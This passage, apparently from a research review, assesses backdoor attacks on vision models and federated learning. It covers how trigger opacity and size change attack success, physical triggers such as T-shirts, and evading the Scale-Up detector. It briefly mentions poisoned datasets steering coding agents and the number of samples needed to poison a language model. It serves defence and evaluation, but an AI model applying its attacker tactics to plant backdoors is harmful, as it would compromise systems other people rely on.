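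The missing experiment would test backdoors at the lower limits. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 30 of 3,550 clients in each of 300 rounds. With random selection, the expected number of malicious updates would be:

at 10%: 300 × 30 × 0.10 = 900

at 0.1%: 300 × 30 × 0.001 = 9

An ASR measured with 900 malicious updates is weak evidence of what nine could do. The lower limits also apply only to systems with many clients. If four organisations train a model together, as in the surveillance study by Kaur and colleagues, a single compromised member makes up 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider attacks unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

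### Triggers that fade, shrink or grow

Most published tests add an identical digital trigger to every image. In practice, compression, lighting and distance all change it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, measured the effect by training networks on triggers of one strength and testing them on others. These are some of their ASRs for a square patch on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, where an opacity of 1.0 is a solid patch:

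| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

A network trained on solid patches had a 100% attack success rate on them but missed more than half of the patches at 50% opacity. One trained on patches at 30% opacity recognised nearly all the more opaque ones. Patches at 20% opacity were too faint for the network to learn well. An attacker who expects the trigger to fade should therefore train on a faint trigger that the network can still learn reliably.

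The attacker can also train on patches of more than one opacity. Using both 100% and 10% opacity raised the worst-case ASR, the lowest over all tested opacities, to 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best attack trained on a single opacity. The lowest scores in these CIFAR-10 tests are close to 10%, which suggests that the researchers kept the target class in the test set. Without that class, the two worst-case ASRs would have been about 92% and 1%.

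The size of this improvement probably depends on testing extremely faint triggers. Training at 30% opacity alone already gave an ASR of at least 88.95% at every test opacity from 20% upwards. Evaluators should therefore report the ASR at every opacity tested, since the worst case depends on the lowest one.

A backdoor can fail when its trigger appears larger than it did in training. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, a network trained with an 8-pixel picture of a bomb as its trigger had an ASR of 99.8% at that size, 72.7% at 20 pixels and 34.1% at 24. A trigger that did nothing would have scored about 28%, so at 24 pixels the backdoor had almost stopped working. A sticker could therefore fail because the camera is too close as well as because it is too far away.

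Lin, Zhao and colleagues also photographed real stickers and sheets of translucent pink plastic and tested the photographs on networks trained with digital triggers. The results followed a similar pattern to the digital tests, but the ASR was generally lower.

Changing the trigger's strength can also help an attacker evade defences. With solid triggers in training and testing, a detector called Scale-Up had an AUC of 0.96. When the attacker used 70% opacity at test time, the AUC fell to 0.62, while the ASR fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%. A defence tested only with triggers that match those used in training may therefore look much better than it is.

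### Physical objects that worked reliably

Experiments with physical objects show that an attacker doesn't need perfect conditions. *Dangerous Cloaking* and a later study used ordinary clothing to hide people from object detectors.

The trigger in *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) was a T-shirt bought online, meant to make the detector miss anyone wearing it. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used T-shirts and hats to attack four popular detectors in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*.

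Ma and colleagues filmed 19 videos, with about 11,800 frames in total, varying the distance, angle, lighting and movement. When the attacker supplied the training data or the finished model, the attack success rate (ASR) was at or near 100% in most videos. The backdoored detectors were as accurate on clean data as detectors without a backdoor. In tests with one of the detectors, the average ASR was still 78% after someone else fine-tuned a backdoored model for a new task.

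This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive ordinary changes in viewing conditions, but the 11,800 images come from only 19 scenes, so they aren't independent. *Dangerous Cloaking* also describes 19 videos with more than 11,800 frames, so the two papers probably share footage and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Success also depended on the attacker's access. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, was harder to attack through the training data alone than detectors that do both in one step. An attacker who controlled the training could overcome this without poisoning more of the data.

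Other studies suggest that triggers hold up better in realistic conditions when they vary across the training images. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that the success of fixed patterns fell significantly as the camera's angle and distance changed. After the attacker used an image generator to put many slightly different versions of an object into the training images, a real basketball worked as the trigger from varied angles and distances. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), with 10% of the data poisoned, a trigger that varies in size had an ASR of 85.86%, compared with 20.35% for an earlier attack. With 2% poisoned, the varying trigger still reached 78.25%.

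Physical triggers have also worked on face recognition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests everyday objects as triggers on three common networks, using unedited photographs. It concludes that the attacks are a realistic threat, although not every object makes a good trigger. In its tests, leading defences consistently failed to stop the attacks. A defence that works against digital patches may therefore fail against real objects.

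These results are consistent with the drops that Lin, Zhao and colleagues measured. A fixed digital trigger often fails when conditions change, but an attacker who prepares for the changes can do much better. A low ASR for an unprepared attack is therefore weak evidence that a camera system is safe.

### Whether poison can reach the training data

All these success rates apply only once the poison is in the training data or the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at how much one website could contribute to a dataset of web images. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog").

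They point out that even 10% of one class would be only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, far less than most papers assume. But a low rate doesn't make an attack impossible. In ImageNet-1K, 10% of a class is over 100 images, and BadNets needed only about 28 mislabelled images for an ASR of 86.7% on the much smaller Imagenette. If attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples however large the dataset, a low rate would be even less of an obstacle there.

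The search results also don't set a firm limit on the attacker, who could publish images on many sites. But the count includes only the images a search returns, and a data collector might then remove some of the attacker's images by deleting duplicates, filtering out suspicious pages or checking the labels.

An attacker can avoid the web by publishing a dataset or a model for others to download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft security article, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Such an attack depends on whether a developer trusts the file, not on the number of sources in a web search.

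The success rates above come from experiments in which researchers poisoned models they had trained or obtained for the purpose, not from documented attacks. The T-shirt videos show real people in real places, but the researchers also controlled the detector. The image search measured one way poisoned data could enter a dataset, but did not involve inserting any.

To document a real attack, an investigator would need a model or dataset that someone other than a researcher had poisoned, evidence of the trigger and its effect, and ideally a record of its use against a victim. Poisoned data alone would not be enough, because a filter might have removed it or the model might not have learned from it. A lack of known cases would not show that attacks are rare, since a successful backdoor is hard to notice. Demonstrations can help researchers estimate the damage an attack could do, but not how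 often attackers try.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A published ASR is often close to an upper bound for an attack that nobody adjusts to new conditions, but it may be a lower bound for an attacker who can improve the method. Neither is a strict limit, as Grond's higher ASR on the transformer shows.

| Published figure | How to read it | Test that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of a clean-label attack without data augmentation | Upper bound for that version under standard training | Retrain with the victim's usual recipe |
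| ASR on a single network design | Uncertain in both directions | Repeat on the network in use, with and without tuning the attack |
| ASR in federated learning with 10% malicious clients | Upper bound for systems with millions of phones | Repeat with 0.1% and 0.01%, selected at random |
| ASR of one fixed digital trigger | Upper bound for the same trigger on camera, lower bound for an attacker who trains on varied triggers | Film real objects after training on both fixed and varied triggers |
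| ASR that remains after a defence, measured with an unadapted attack | Lower bound against an attacker who knows the defence | Let the attacker adapt the trigger and the training |

The most informative test would have different teams attack and train the model. The attackers would submit a fixed number of poisoned samples without knowing the network or the training settings. The other team would filter the data and train a model as it normally does, alongside a clean reference model. The attackers would photograph their trigger in places that neither team had used before, and an evaluator would measure the attack success rate (ASR) on both models.

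The attackers should get several attempts, with time to improve their method after each failure. The first attempt would show how well the published attack transfers without changes, and later attempts would show how much a persistent attacker could improve on it. Repeating the test with several training teams would show whether the result depends on how one team trains its models.
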